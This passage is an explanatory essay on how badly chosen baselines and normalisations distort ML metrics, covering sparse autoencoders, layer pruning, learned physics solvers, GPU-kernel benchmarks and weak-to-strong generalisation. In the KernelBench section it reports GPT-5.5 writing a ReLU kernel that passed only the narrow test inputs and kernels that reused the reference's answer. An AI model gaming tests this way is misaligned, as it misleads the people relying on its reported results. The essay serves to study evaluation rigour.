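Loss recovered makes the three autoencoders look almost equally good, while the compute comparison spreads them over a factor of 25. The compute comparison may well overstate the differences, because the curve is nearly flat at the full model's end and a small rise in loss there corresponds to a large reduction in compute. The size of that reduction depends on the curve's exponent. If the exponent were −0.1 instead of −0.05, a loss of 3.16 would correspond to 31% of the compute instead of 10%. The same rise in loss can therefore correspond to very different reductions in compute in two model families.

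The measure also has practical limits. Gao and colleagues had a series of smaller models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, but few outside researchers have such a series for the models they study. Two models with the same loss can also differ in what they can do. A damaged GPT-4 might keep most of its abilities and lose a few completely, while a model trained on a tenth of the compute might be somewhat worse at everything.

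Researchers can report the rise in loss itself, 0.16 in the example, without an ablation or a curve. Gao and colleagues plotted it alongside a measure of how far the model's predicted probabilities had moved. But readers have no obvious way to tell whether 0.16 is a lot, which is why researchers normalise it.

### Why the old metric survives

Researchers continued to use loss recovered with zero ablation after this criticism. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses it as one of eight measures to evaluate more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. Later in 2025, Xu and colleagues used it to compare their own design with three others on GPT-2.

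There is a reasonable case for keeping zero ablation as the reference. Within one layer of one model, on the same text, *L*_orig and *L*_zero are constants. Loss recovered is then the raw loss on a different scale, so it ranks autoencoders in the same order and preserves the relative size of the gaps between them. A bad reference only hides how large those gaps are. Zero ablation also takes little compute and requires few choices, whereas the result of average ablation depends on which texts the researcher averages over, as it does for circuits. Keeping zero ablation also lets researchers compare new scores with older ones for the same layer and text.

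Researchers can also avoid the compressed scale by comparing sparsity at equal scores. Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that their design needed about half as many active features as the standard one to reach comparable fidelity. Equal scores at the same layer mean equal losses whichever reference is used, so zero ablation cannot have distorted that comparison.

Percentage improvements in the score are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues report that one component of their design improved loss recovered by 1.75% in one setting. If that is a relative change, a score of 50% would rise to 50.9%, reducing the remaining damage by less than 2%. A score of 97% would rise to 98.7%, removing more than half of the remaining damage.

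Karvonen and colleagues found clear differences in loss recovered between designs with fewer than 100 active features, but most designs scored about the same with 100 to 500. They compared the designs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, where the denominator is constant, so the raw losses must have converged too, and the reference did not cause the convergence.

Even with a better reference, low loss would not guarantee useful features. The Matryoshka design came fifth of seven on loss recovered at low feature counts, and replacing zero ablation with a milder floor would not change that rank. Yet in the usual range of sparsity it did best on five of the eight measures, including how well single features match known concepts and how cleanly features separate unrelated concepts. Karvonen and colleagues consider a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity necessary but not sufficient. Their charts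 include principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that reconstructs activations perfectly but uses about as many components at once as the vector has numbers, so it gains nothing in sparsity.

### Accuracy ratios without a guessing floor

Researchers who modify a model often divide its new accuracy by that of the original, or base, model to report how much of its ability survives. This plain ratio gives credit for guessing on multiple-choice tests.

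If the base model's accuracy on a four-option test is 0.60, a modified model that only guesses has an accuracy of 0.25 and a ratio of 0.42. It appears to have kept 42% of the base model's ability when it has kept none. Correcting both accuracies for guessing reduces the ratio to 0. Without the correction, a guessing model's ratio is higher when the base model is weaker, reaching 0.83 for a base accuracy of 0.30.

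A current example comes from Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. Model organisms are language models that researchers have deliberately trained to show a particular behaviour, such as a bias, to test whether interpretability methods can find it. Wang and colleagues argue that this training often damages the model in other ways, which makes it a poor stand-in for a real one. Their October 2026 paper proposes several checks, including general knowledge on the multiple-choice test MMLU, accuracy in the model's special field, and chat quality on MT-Bench, where another model grades the answers. For each of these three,

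score = min(organism's result / base model's result, 1)

They normalise because the checks use different units, and for some a higher raw value is worse. They cap the ratio at 1 to allow for organisms that outperform the base model.

None of the three ratios subtracts the score a model would get with no ability. MMLU has four options per question, so a model that guesses gets a ratio of 0.25 divided by the base model's accuracy. The medical benchmarks behind the clinical organisms have between 4 and 13 options, so the ratio from guessing depends on the mix of questions. MT-Bench grades start at 1, but this matters less. If the base model averaged 7 and an organism 6, the plain ratio would be 0.86, and subtracting 1 from both would give 0.83.

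Another of their checks does account for chance. A judge model classifies a piece of reasoning as written by either the organism or the base model. If *d* is the share it classifies correctly, the score is 2(1 − *d*), again capped at 1. An organism scores 1 if the judge does no better than chance (*d* = 0.5) and 0 if the judge is always right. Combining this check with the accuracy ratios gives them unequal weight. An organism loses a full point on this check if the judge is always right, but only 0.58 on an accuracy ratio if its own accuracy falls from 0.60 to chance.

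The missing floor probably does not undermine the paper's main comparison of training methods. Wang and colleagues found that organisms trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers kept more of the base model's medical accuracy than organisms trained directly on target answers. The average gap ranged from 0.097 to 0.169 across the three biases they tested. Ignoring the cap, subtracting a common chance level would widen these gaps. With a base accuracy of 0.60 and four answer options, a gap of 0.134 would become 0.23.

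Wang and colleagues say a score of 1 means that the organism is indistinguishable from the base model, but because of the cap, an organism with an accuracy of 0.70 also scores 1 when the base model's accuracy is 0.60. The cap also biases noisy scores downwards, just as setting negative scores to zero biases them upwards. The judge's accuracy is measured on 100 questions, so at *d* = 0.5 its standard error is 0.05, and the standard error of the uncapped score is 0.10. A truly indistinguishable organism would therefore average about 0.96 after capping.

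### Cosine similarity as a measure of layer importance

A vector's length is another denominator that can hide what matters. The cosine similarity of two vectors is

cos(*x*, *y*) = *x* · *y* / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖)

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers have used it to find layers that a model can do without. They score each layer as 1 minus the cosine similarity between its input and output, averaged over tokens. A layer that barely changes the vector's direction scores near 0, and they take it to be unimportant.

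*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by removing layers one at a time from three open models and measuring accuracy on ten datasets. The test excluded the first two and last two layers, which are plainly important. The correlation between a layer's score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo. As expected, removing high-scoring layers tended to lower accuracy more, but the score accounted for only 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation. In OLMo, layer 16 had a very low score, yet removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66%.

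They also report that the cosine score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This is weaker evidence against the score than the correlations are, because with 28 layers a random order would put about 96.4% of them in the wrong place, and even a good measure would often miss by one or two ranks.

Their proof that a low score can hide an essential layer uses a tiny constructed model. Its activations have three numbers, and it answers "class A" if the first is larger than the second and "class B" otherwise. The third number has no effect on the answer. With convenient values, the model works as follows when the right answer is A:

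| Step | Activations afterwards | Layer's cosine score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1, 0) | |
| Layer 1 adds 100 to the third number | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 |
| Layer 2 adds 1 to the first number | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 |
| Layer 3 adds 100 times the first number to itself and subtracts 100 from the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 |

The model correctly answers A. Without layer 2, the first number is still 0 when it reaches layer 3, so layer 3 has nothing to amplify. The activations end at (0, 1, 0), and the model answers B. Without layer 1, the activations end at (101, 1, −100), and the model still answers A. The cosine score therefore rates the dispensable layer 1 as far more important than the essential layer 2.

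Layer 2 scores low because the irrelevant third number makes the vector about 100 units long, so a change of 1 barely changes its direction. If the third number were 0, the same change would score 0.29. Layer 3 then makes the small change decisive. The published proof has small errors in the weights of the first two layers and in the formula for layer 3's score, but both are easy to fix and the conclusion holds.

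The construction leaves out attention and the rescaling that real models apply to activations between layers. It proves that the failure is possible, and the experiments show that low-scoring layers can matter in practice. Layer 16 of OLMo plausibly matters for the same reason, but that is a guess.

The choice of measure has affected conclusions about how models work. Earlier plots of cosine scores suggested that the same layers matter for every task. Hinostroza and colleagues plotted the loss of accuracy instead and found that removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems and by about 1% on a set of coding problems.

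They propose measuring importance directly. If *A* is the full model's accuracy, *A*₋ the accuracy without the layer and *r* the accuracy of random guessing, then

importance = 1 − max(*A*₋ − *r*, 0) / max(*A* − *r*, 0)

This ratio sets zero ability at chance, so a model reduced to guessing has kept none. However, its denominator is small when the full model is barely better than chance. If *r* is 0.25, *A* is 0.27 and *A*₋ is 0.29, a gain of 2 points gives an importance of −1. Hinostroza and colleagues advise against using the measure when the full model does worse than chance, but it is also unreliable when the model does only slightly better than chance.

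Direct measurement also takes longer. Computing cosine scores for every layer takes one pass through the data, while measuring accuracy takes one pass per layer. Choosing which quarter of Llama-3-8B to remove took an average of 8.6 minutes with cosine scores and 4.6 hours with accuracy. When the researchers chose layers separately for each task, the slower method gave an average accuracy of 67.5% over eight benchmarks, compared with 59.5% for cosine scores and 70.0% for the intact model.

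That advantage depends on the data. When the researchers chose layers using only general web text, the accuracy measure gave an average of 50.2%, while cosine scores gave about 60% whatever data they used. Further training after the removal also nearly closed the gap. The two methods then reached 60.5 and 59.6 on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy 100, and removing layers at random did almost as well. The cosine score may be good enough for light pruning followed by retraining, but it is much weaker evidence about which layers a model relies on.

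## Speed-ups measured against a slow baseline

A slow program is a bad reference in much the same way as a zeroed layer, because almost anything beats it. But while loss recovered rarely goes above 100%, a speed-up has no upper limit. Researchers calculate it as

speed-up = *T*_ref / *T*_new

*T*_ref is the time the reference program takes, and *T*_new is the time the new program takes on the same job. Speed is the inverse of time, so the speed-up is the new program's speed divided by the reference program's speed. The new program's time can shrink towards zero, and an author can choose a very slow reference.

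Suppose method A takes 3 seconds and method B takes 2.

| Reference time | Speed-up of A | Speed-up of B | B's speed-up divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| 30 seconds | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 seconds | 0.83 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

Halving the reference time halves both speed-ups, but B remains 1.5 times as fast as A because *T*_ref cancels. Readers can therefore rank two methods on the same task even with a bad reference, but they cannot tell whether either method is worth adopting. A, for example, is slower than the fastest reference in the table, which is the program it was supposed to replace.

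### Learned solvers for physics equations

Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as pressure and temperature vary over space and time. Standard solvers compute approximate solutions on a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to find solutions faster.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed these claims for equations related to fluids. They searched the publication lists of 258 researchers and every article that cited either of two key papers. Of 358 candidates, 82 compared the speed or cost of a learned solver with that of a standard one, and 76 of these claimed that the learned solver won. They then checked each winning claim against two rules:

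- **Equal accuracy or equal running time.** A standard solver can also run faster if it is allowed to be less accurate. In two dimensions, a grid that is 8 times coarser has 64 times fewer points, and many solvers can then take time steps 8 times as long, so the run is about 512 times faster. An author who compares a rough network with the fine-grid solver that produced its training data credits the network with this factor. McGreivy and Hakim point out that the same reasoning could make a solver orders of magnitude faster than itself.
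- **An efficient standard method.** The best solver for a given equation can be orders of magnitude faster than a poor choice. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026), a review that cites their work, adds a related warning about comparing a network trained for one equation and geometry with a software library designed to handle many.

Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule. Of these, 25 used an inefficient standard method, and the other 35 broke only the accuracy rule. The true number may be higher, because McGreivy and Hakim counted an article as passing a rule when they were unsure. The 14 articles that passed both rules tended to claim smaller gains.

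McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the learned solvers lost seven. The speed-up claimed in the most-cited article fell from about 1,000 times to 7 times. Another solver went from 24 times faster than the baseline to 10 times slower, and a third from 12 times faster to between 35 and 500 times slower. The ten articles were mostly highly cited ones on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so this loss rate is not an estimate for the whole field.

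Authors also choose whether to report a speed comparison. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard solver, 80% mentioned this in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim compared them with 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, a method known to be slower than standard solvers on these problems. Only 8% of those abstracts mentioned efficiency relative to standard solvers.

### Later audits

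McGreivy and Hakim did not cover solid mechanics. *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (Yang and Wang, 2026) applies similar rules to software that decides where to put material in a structure, for example to make it as stiff as possible. Yang and Wang changed one part of the comparison at a time, which shows how much each contributes. The table gives their results for Optimize Any Topology (OAT), a model that generates designs, on a 256 × 256 grid.

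| Comparison | OAT's speed-up | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Running times from the original article | 134 | |
| Both released programs on one workstation | 78.6 | 1.7-fold |
| Efficient version of the same classical algorithm | 18.6 | 4.2-fold |
| Efficient version, timed only until its design matches OAT's | 3.47 | 5.4-fold |

The last figure depends on what counts as a match. Under the rule Yang and Wang fixed in advance, which compared only stiffness, the speed-up was 1.72. They later added a limit on material, because a design can become stiffer by using more of it. This made matching harder for the classical program and raised OAT's speed-up to 3.47. They also picked the matching point after the runs, which favours the classical program, since a real user wouldn't know when to stop.

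Results for the other methods they tested varied. A graph-based method was 4.9 and 10.8 times as fast as its authors' classical code on the two largest problems, but took 2.0 to 6.5 times as long as the efficient version to reach the same quality. For a network that estimates thermal conductivity, the article's figures implied speed-ups of 2,280 to 24,747 times, but the speed-up over a better solver was 3.6 times. One design generator was still more than 16,000 times as fast at matched quality, but its classical competitor ran over 4,600 structural analyses per design, and Yang and Wang did not test whether a more efficient algorithm would need fewer.

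They also audited 28 published speed claims from a random sample. Language models judged that 8 of them (29%) lacked evidence of equal design quality, while the researchers counted 11 in their own review. The 29% covers only the equal-quality rule, so comparing it with the 79% for fluid equations doesn't show which field is more careful.

Neural networks can still be faster than a strong baseline. Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, compared one type of neural network with a well-suited classical solver on each of three problems. On all three, the networks were faster at low to moderate accuracy, and the classical solvers did better at high accuracy. A speed-up figure therefore means little unless the author also gives the accuracy. On one problem, the flow of fluid through porous rock, doubling the training data from 4,000 to 8,000 examples reduced the network's error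 only from 0.56% to 0.49%, while the classical solver could reduce its error further by refining its grid.

Part of the network's advantage on that problem came from hardware. The classical solver needed far fewer arithmetic operations to reach the same error, but it ran on a single processor core. The network was slightly faster on an ordinary processor, and roughly ten times faster again on a graphics processor (GPU).

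Huang and Stuart deliberately left out the cost of producing training data and training the network. A user who has to pay that cost recovers it only after enough uses:

break-even number of uses = preparation time / (classical time per use − network time per use)

If preparation takes 100 hours (360,000 seconds) and the network cuts each solution from 10 seconds to 1, it breaks even after 360,000/9, or 40,000, uses. The number can be much higher. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) reports a re-test of one published network that would break even after about 16 million uses if only the network's own computation counted, and would never break even if the whole process were timed.

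### AI-written GPU code

A GPU kernel is a low-level program that performs an operation such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run, so developers test whether language models can write them. *KernelBench* (2025) tests models on writing faster replacements for code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Its main measure is the share of tasks on which the new code is correct and more than *p* times as fast as the PyTorch code. With *p* = 1, the models of the time succeeded on fewer than 20% of tasks on average.

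The baseline was PyTorch's default mode, which runs operations one at a time. PyTorch can also compile a whole program and merge its operations, but the compiled version was sometimes slower on small tasks, so neither mode is the faster baseline for every task.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, found a larger problem, which is that the usual KernelBench reference leaves off a PyTorch setting called TF32. This one-line setting makes ordinary 32-bit calculations use the special matrix-multiplication circuits in recent Nvidia GPUs, at slightly lower precision. A model could therefore appear to achieve a large speed-up just by turning it on. The researchers estimate that TF32 makes the reference more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the tasks.

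They switched it on and added stricter correctness tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the best of the seven models they tested in May 2026, and its geometric mean speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its code was slower than PyTorch on average. It still beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks, but its losses were proportionally larger than its wins.

The new reference is not perfectly fair either. A kernel that keeps full 32-bit precision is now compared with a reference that computes less precisely, a mild version of the accuracy mismatch in the physics papers. Zhang and colleagues consider the loss of precision negligible for running neural networks. On the other hand, they kept PyTorch's default mode for the reference and expect compiled code would have been harder to beat on the more complex tasks.

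The result also doesn't show that GPT-5.5 can't improve on fast code. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in a 16-bit format, for which PyTorch uses the special circuits by default, GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 on tasks that chain several operations together. Scores would probably also have been higher if the models had been allowed to revise their code after seeing how it ran.

Other benchmarks use more demanding references. *FastKernels* (2026) compares new kernels with those in the software that companies use to run language models. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) compares them with the minimum run time the hardware allows. If that minimum is calculated correctly, the ratio of it to a kernel's run time cannot exceed 1, and a lower ratio means more room for improvement.

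### Wrong programs and faulty timers

An incorrect program can also produce a large speed-up. One KernelBench task is to implement ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. All the test inputs were between 0 and 1, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the shape used in the test. The kernel passed with a speed-up of 374. One such result raises the geometric mean over 100 tasks by about 6%, and would raise an arithmetic mean by 3.7.

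Zhang and colleagues caught such kernels by multiplying the test inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. They measured the effects of these stricter tests and of the faster reference separately. On tasks with a single operation, the stricter tests reduced GPT-5.5's average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster reference then reduced it to 0.90. On tasks with several operations, the faster reference alone reduced the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the stricter tests then reduced it to 0.85. The slow baseline therefore caused most of the inflation on tasks with several operations, while incorrect kernels caused a substantial part of it on tasks with one.

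Earlier work found other gaps in the correctness checks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that KernelBench ran the reference just before the new kernel, so a kernel could reuse the reference's answer instead of computing its own.

Stopping the timer too early can also inflate a speed-up. A GPU works in the background, so a timer that stops when the main processor has handed over the work can miss nearly all of the GPU's running time. If the reference takes 10 milliseconds and the new kernel takes 5, the true speed-up is 2. If the new kernel's timer stops after 0.02 milliseconds, the reported speed-up is 500.

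A weak baseline inflates every program's speed-up on a task by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking. An incorrect program or a faulty timer can inflate a single result and put a useless program in first place, and replacing the weak baseline corrects neither error.

Even a correct speed-up applies only to the part of the work that someone timed. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) uses Amdahl's law to calculate the effect on the whole. If an operation takes a share *s* of the total running time and becomes σ times as fast, then

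share of total time saved = *s* × (1 − 1/σ)

Speeding up an operation by a factor of 1.235 saves 0.6% of the total time if the operation takes 3% of that time, and 7.6% if it takes 40%. The paper gives 9% for the second case, which does not follow from its formula.

### Anthropic's training-code task

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported speed-ups from a test that Anthropic runs on each new Claude model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

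Because the starting code is the same, its running time cancels when we compare these figures. If the original code took 52 minutes, Opus 4's version would take about 17 minutes, the human's 13 and Mythos Preview's 1. Mythos Preview's code is therefore about 17 times as fast as Opus 4's and 13 times as fast as the human's. The comparison with the human depends on who was chosen and how long they had, since the researcher might get well beyond a fourfold speed-up with another week.

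The size of the figures depends on the starting code. If Anthropic had started with code twice as fast, the same finished programs would have scored 1.5, 2 and 26. In practice the finished programs might also have changed, because Claude and the human write them by editing the starting code. Better starting code would already include the easiest improvements, which could help a weak programmer more than a strong one. The baseline therefore cancels exactly only for the code Anthropic used. Anthropic advises readers not to focus on the 52, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and says that it is not a real-world training speed-up.

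The figure of 52 is also a poor measure of the speed of research as a whole. It measures how fast the finished code runs, not how quickly Claude wrote it or how quickly a research team makes discoveries. By Amdahl's law, if running training code took up half of a project's time and became 52 times as fast, the whole project would go 1.96 times as fast. If it took up a tenth, the project would go only 1.11 times as fast. Code for a large training run is usually much more optimised already, so a gain of 52 times there is unlikely.

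Anthropic's broader estimates are much lower. In a March 2026 survey of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, and Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of the code. The test doesn't include review or the choice of what to work on, the latter because Anthropic sets the goal and the measure of success in advance.

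## When the floor and the ceiling are both measured

Some floor-ceiling ratios divide by the difference between two measured scores, rather than by one measured time as a speed-up does. This difference is usually noisier than either score and can be close to zero. One example is the performance gap recovered (PGR), a common measure in research on supervising advanced AI.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

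Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced PGR to study a problem that could arise if AI systems become better than people at important tasks. People would then have to train systems whose answers they cannot reliably check. The researchers, working at OpenAI, let a small language model stand in for the people and a large one for the advanced system. The experiment has three steps:

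1. Fine-tune (train further) a small model on correct answers. This model is the weak supervisor, and its test accuracy *W* is the floor.
2. Let the weak supervisor label new examples, and fine-tune a large model on those labels, mistakes included. This model is the student, with accuracy *S*.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy *C* is the ceiling.

A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also copy its mistakes and score *W*. Burns and colleagues found that students almost always did better than that, and they call this weak-to-strong generalisation. Their explanation is that the large model already knows a lot about the task, so the weak labels only need to bring that knowledge out. PGR measures how far this succeeds:

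PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1, or 100%, means it matches the ceiling. Later work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same formula.

Raw accuracy measures how good the student is, while PGR measures how much of the large model's potential the weak labels brought out. A student that scores 80% has a PGR of 91% if its supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling is 82%, but a PGR of only 10% if the supervisor scored 78% and the ceiling is 98%. PGR also needs no correction for guessing, because that correction shifts and scales all three accuracies equally and cancels out.

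Accuracy and PGR can move in opposite directions. Suppose a supervisor scores 40%, its student scores 50% and the ceiling is 60%. PGR is then 50%. If a larger model reaches 52% as a student but has a ceiling of 80%, PGR falls to 30%, although the new student is more accurate. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues found that PGR fell as the student model grew.

The other results varied widely. On 22 language tasks, the median PGR was often above 50% for the largest students. It was only about 10% for reward models, which predict which of two chatbot responses a person would prefer. On the language tasks, rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student.

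### How the three errors combine

Let *r* stand for PGR. If the three accuracies change by small amounts d*S*, d*C* and d*W*, then *r* changes by about

d*r* ≈ (d*S* − *r* d*C* − (1 − *r*) d*W*) / (*C* − *W*)

Let *s*, *c* and *w* be the standard errors of *S*, *C* and *W*. If the errors are independent, squaring and averaging gives

SE(PGR) ≈ √(*s*² + *r*²*c*² + (1 − *r*)²*w*²) / (*C* − *W*)

The measurement error in the student's score always counts in full. As that score rises from the floor to the ceiling, the supervisor's error counts for less and the ceiling's error counts for more.

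Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, published the accuracies needed to apply this formula. They tested large DeepSeek and Llama 3 models, supervised by smaller models from the same families, on GSM8K, which has 1,319 school-level mathematics questions, and on a 500-question version of the harder MATH test. The table gives results for students trained directly on the weak labels, with standard errors from the formula above.

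| Model and test | Supervisor | Ceiling | Gap in points | Student | PGR | Standard error of PGR | Effect of one more correct answer on PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.36% | 75.66% | 27.30 | 62.39% | 51.4% | 6 points | 0.3 points |
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.80% | 80.36% | 5.56 | 75.20% | 7.2% | 29 points | 1.4 points |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4% | 19.6% | 8.2 | 16.8% | 65.9% | 26 points | 2.4 points |
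| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8% | 33.2% | 9.4 | 27.2% | 36.2% | 26 points | 2.1 points |

For DeepSeek on MATH, the standard errors of the student, ceiling and supervisor are 1.67, 1.78 and 1.42 percentage points. The formula gives

√(1.67² + 0.66² × 1.78² + 0.34² × 1.42²) / 8.2 = 2.10 / 8.2 = 0.26

The usual 95% interval runs from 16% to 116%, and Fieller's method gives 16% to 138%. The result is therefore evidence that the student beat its supervisor, but it gives little information about how much of the gap the student closed. The two GSM8K results use the same questions, but one has a standard error nearly five times the other's because its gap is about a fifth as large.

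These figures assume independent errors, but all three models answered the same questions, so their errors are probably correlated and partly cancel. If the models' standard errors are similar and the correlation between any two models' correctness on each question is ρ, the standard error of PGR is multiplied by about √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 26 points to 18.

Researchers who have the individual answers do not need to assume a correlation. For each question, they can calculate

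*e* = *s*ᵢ − *r c*ᵢ − (1 − *r*) *w*ᵢ

where *s*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ and *w*ᵢ are 1 if the student, ceiling and supervisor answer question *i* correctly and 0 if they do not. The standard deviation of *e*, divided by the square root of the number of questions and then by the gap, gives the standard error with the correlations included. It still leaves out the variation between training runs, since fine-tuning the same model again with a different random seed would give a slightly different accuracy.

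### Why PGR can exceed 100%

Shi and colleagues proposed a two-stage training method. The first stage discards questions on which the supervisor gives inconsistent answers over ten attempts. The second lets the improved student answer the discarded questions, adds its consistent answers to the training data, and trains the original large model again. For DeepSeek on MATH, PGR rose from 65.9% to 119.5% after the first stage, 126.8% after the second, and 134.1% after a further round.

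Noise could explain much of the excess over 100%. When the ceiling is above the floor, PGR exceeds 100% whenever the student beats the ceiling, so the excess can be tested by comparing their accuracies directly. The first-stage student scored 21.2% and the ceiling 19.6%, a difference of 8 questions out of 500. If the errors are independent, that difference is only about 0.6 standard errors.

The 119.5% is also the highest of seven PGRs, one for each filter setting, and the lowest was 7.3%. Picking the highest adds to the problem because it tends to favour a setting that did well partly by chance on those 500 questions.

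Shi and colleagues then tested 13 of their DeepSeek students on 5,000 MATH questions. The supervisor's accuracy fell from 11.4% to 9.34%, while the ceiling rose from 19.6% to 20.12%. The number of students with a PGR above 100% fell from seven to three. The first-stage PGR fell from 119.5% to 98.5%, and the PGR of a student that had exactly matched the ceiling fell to 76.4%.

Shi and colleagues attribute the lower PGRs to the supervisor's lower accuracy, but this explains little of the change. If only the supervisor's accuracy had changed, the 119.5% would have fallen to 115.6%, and the 100% would have stayed the same. Most of the fall came from the students scoring lower on the larger test and the ceiling scoring higher. They conclude that the 500 questions are a reliable substitute for the full set, which is reasonable for a rough picture of accuracy but not for a claim that a student has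 closed the whole gap.

A student can also be truly better than its ceiling. The ceiling is the accuracy produced by one way of training on correct answers, so a better training method can exceed it even with worse labels. On the 5,000 questions, the best student scored 21.3%, 1.18 points above the ceiling, or about 1.5 standard errors if the errors are independent. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) reports a similar result for the hardest MATH problems, where students trained on pairs of answers, one probably right and one probably wrong, scored higher than a model fine-tuned on correct solutions.

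### How a poorly trained ceiling raises PGR

The third explanation for a PGR above 100% is a ceiling that is too low. Suppose the supervisor scores 60% and the student 70%.

| Ceiling's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|
| 80% | 50% |
| 75% | 67% |
| 72% | 83% |
| 70% | 100% |
| 68% | 125% |

The student is the same in every row. A researcher who trains the ceiling model badly, for example with an unsuitable learning rate, can therefore report a higher PGR without improving the student. For DeepSeek on MATH, a ceiling one point lower would have raised PGR from 66% to 75%.

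Fine-tuning a model on correct answers does not always elicit its full ability. In early tests with Llama 3 70B, Yang and colleagues found that a few worked examples in the prompt largely elicited the model's ability on GSM8K and MATH. Fine-tuning made little difference or reduced performance, which they attributed to unstable training. A ceiling measured by fine-tuning that model could therefore be well below what it can do.

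Researchers also tend to put more effort into the student, because it is what they are trying to improve. Shi and colleagues report many filter settings for their students but only one ceiling for each model and test. Trying several training settings for the ceiling too would make the comparison fairer.

Burns and colleagues faced a related problem with reward models. Students did better if they were first trained to predict the text of the conversations, without using data on which responses people preferred. This step also helped models trained on correct labels, so the old ceiling was no longer a fair reference, and they trained a new one. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, and the extra step raises the student from 61% to 64% and the ceiling from 70% to 73%. PGR rises from 10% to 40% with the old ceiling, but only to 31% with the new one. In their experiments, the step still improved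 PGR by approximately 10–20% against the new ceiling.

The floor also depends on the researcher's choices. Burns and colleagues usually fine-tuned the supervisor on correct answers, while Shi and colleagues used chat models without further training. For a given student below the ceiling, a lower floor raises PGR. Two papers can therefore report different PGRs for equally accurate students, even if the ceiling is the same.

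### When the supervisor matches or beats the ceiling

A larger or newer model is not always better after fine-tuning. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, used Mistral-7B to supervise Llama 3 8B. On two of four tests, the supervisor scored higher than the ceiling. The paper left PGR blank in these cases and called it invalid.

The table shows why. The first two rows come from Hellaswag, a test of common-sense reasoning. Guo and Yang did not report PGRs for these rows, so the table gives the values the formula would have produced. They reported the PGRs in the last two rows, including one from ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, on which Llama 2 7B supervised Llama 3 8B.

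| Test and training | Supervisor | Ceiling | Student | Student's gain in points | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellaswag, all weak labels | 89.4% | 89.1% | 86.6% | −2.8 | about +930% (left blank) |
| Hellaswag, filtered labels | 89.4% | 89.1% | 90.0% | +0.6 | about −200% (left blank) |
| GSM8K, all weak labels | 11.6% | 12.6% | 9.2% | −2.4 | −243% |
| ETHICS, all weak labels | 79.0% | 86.5% | 60.5% | −18.5 | −244% |

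On Hellaswag, the negative gap reverses the ranking of the two students, so leaving these cells blank was right. But the rule removes only negative gaps, and small positive gaps can also make PGR misleading. The GSM8K and ETHICS students have almost the same PGR, although one scored 2.4 points below its supervisor and the other 18.5.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) report more extreme values in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They trained reward models from the Llama and Qwen families on six sets of human or AI preferences, and ran each training method three times with different random seeds. Accuracy is the share of response pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher. SEAM and ANCHOR are two of the training methods they compared, and "naive" means training directly on the weak labels.

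| Model and data | Training method | Gap in points | Student's gain in points | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | ANCHOR | 5.31 | +3.57 | 67% |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | SEAM | 5.31 | −15.67 | −295% |
| Qwen, Anthropic Helpful | SEAM | 0.26 | −3.42 | −1,315% |
| Qwen, PKU-SafeRLHF | Naive | 0.08 | +0.82 | 1,025% |
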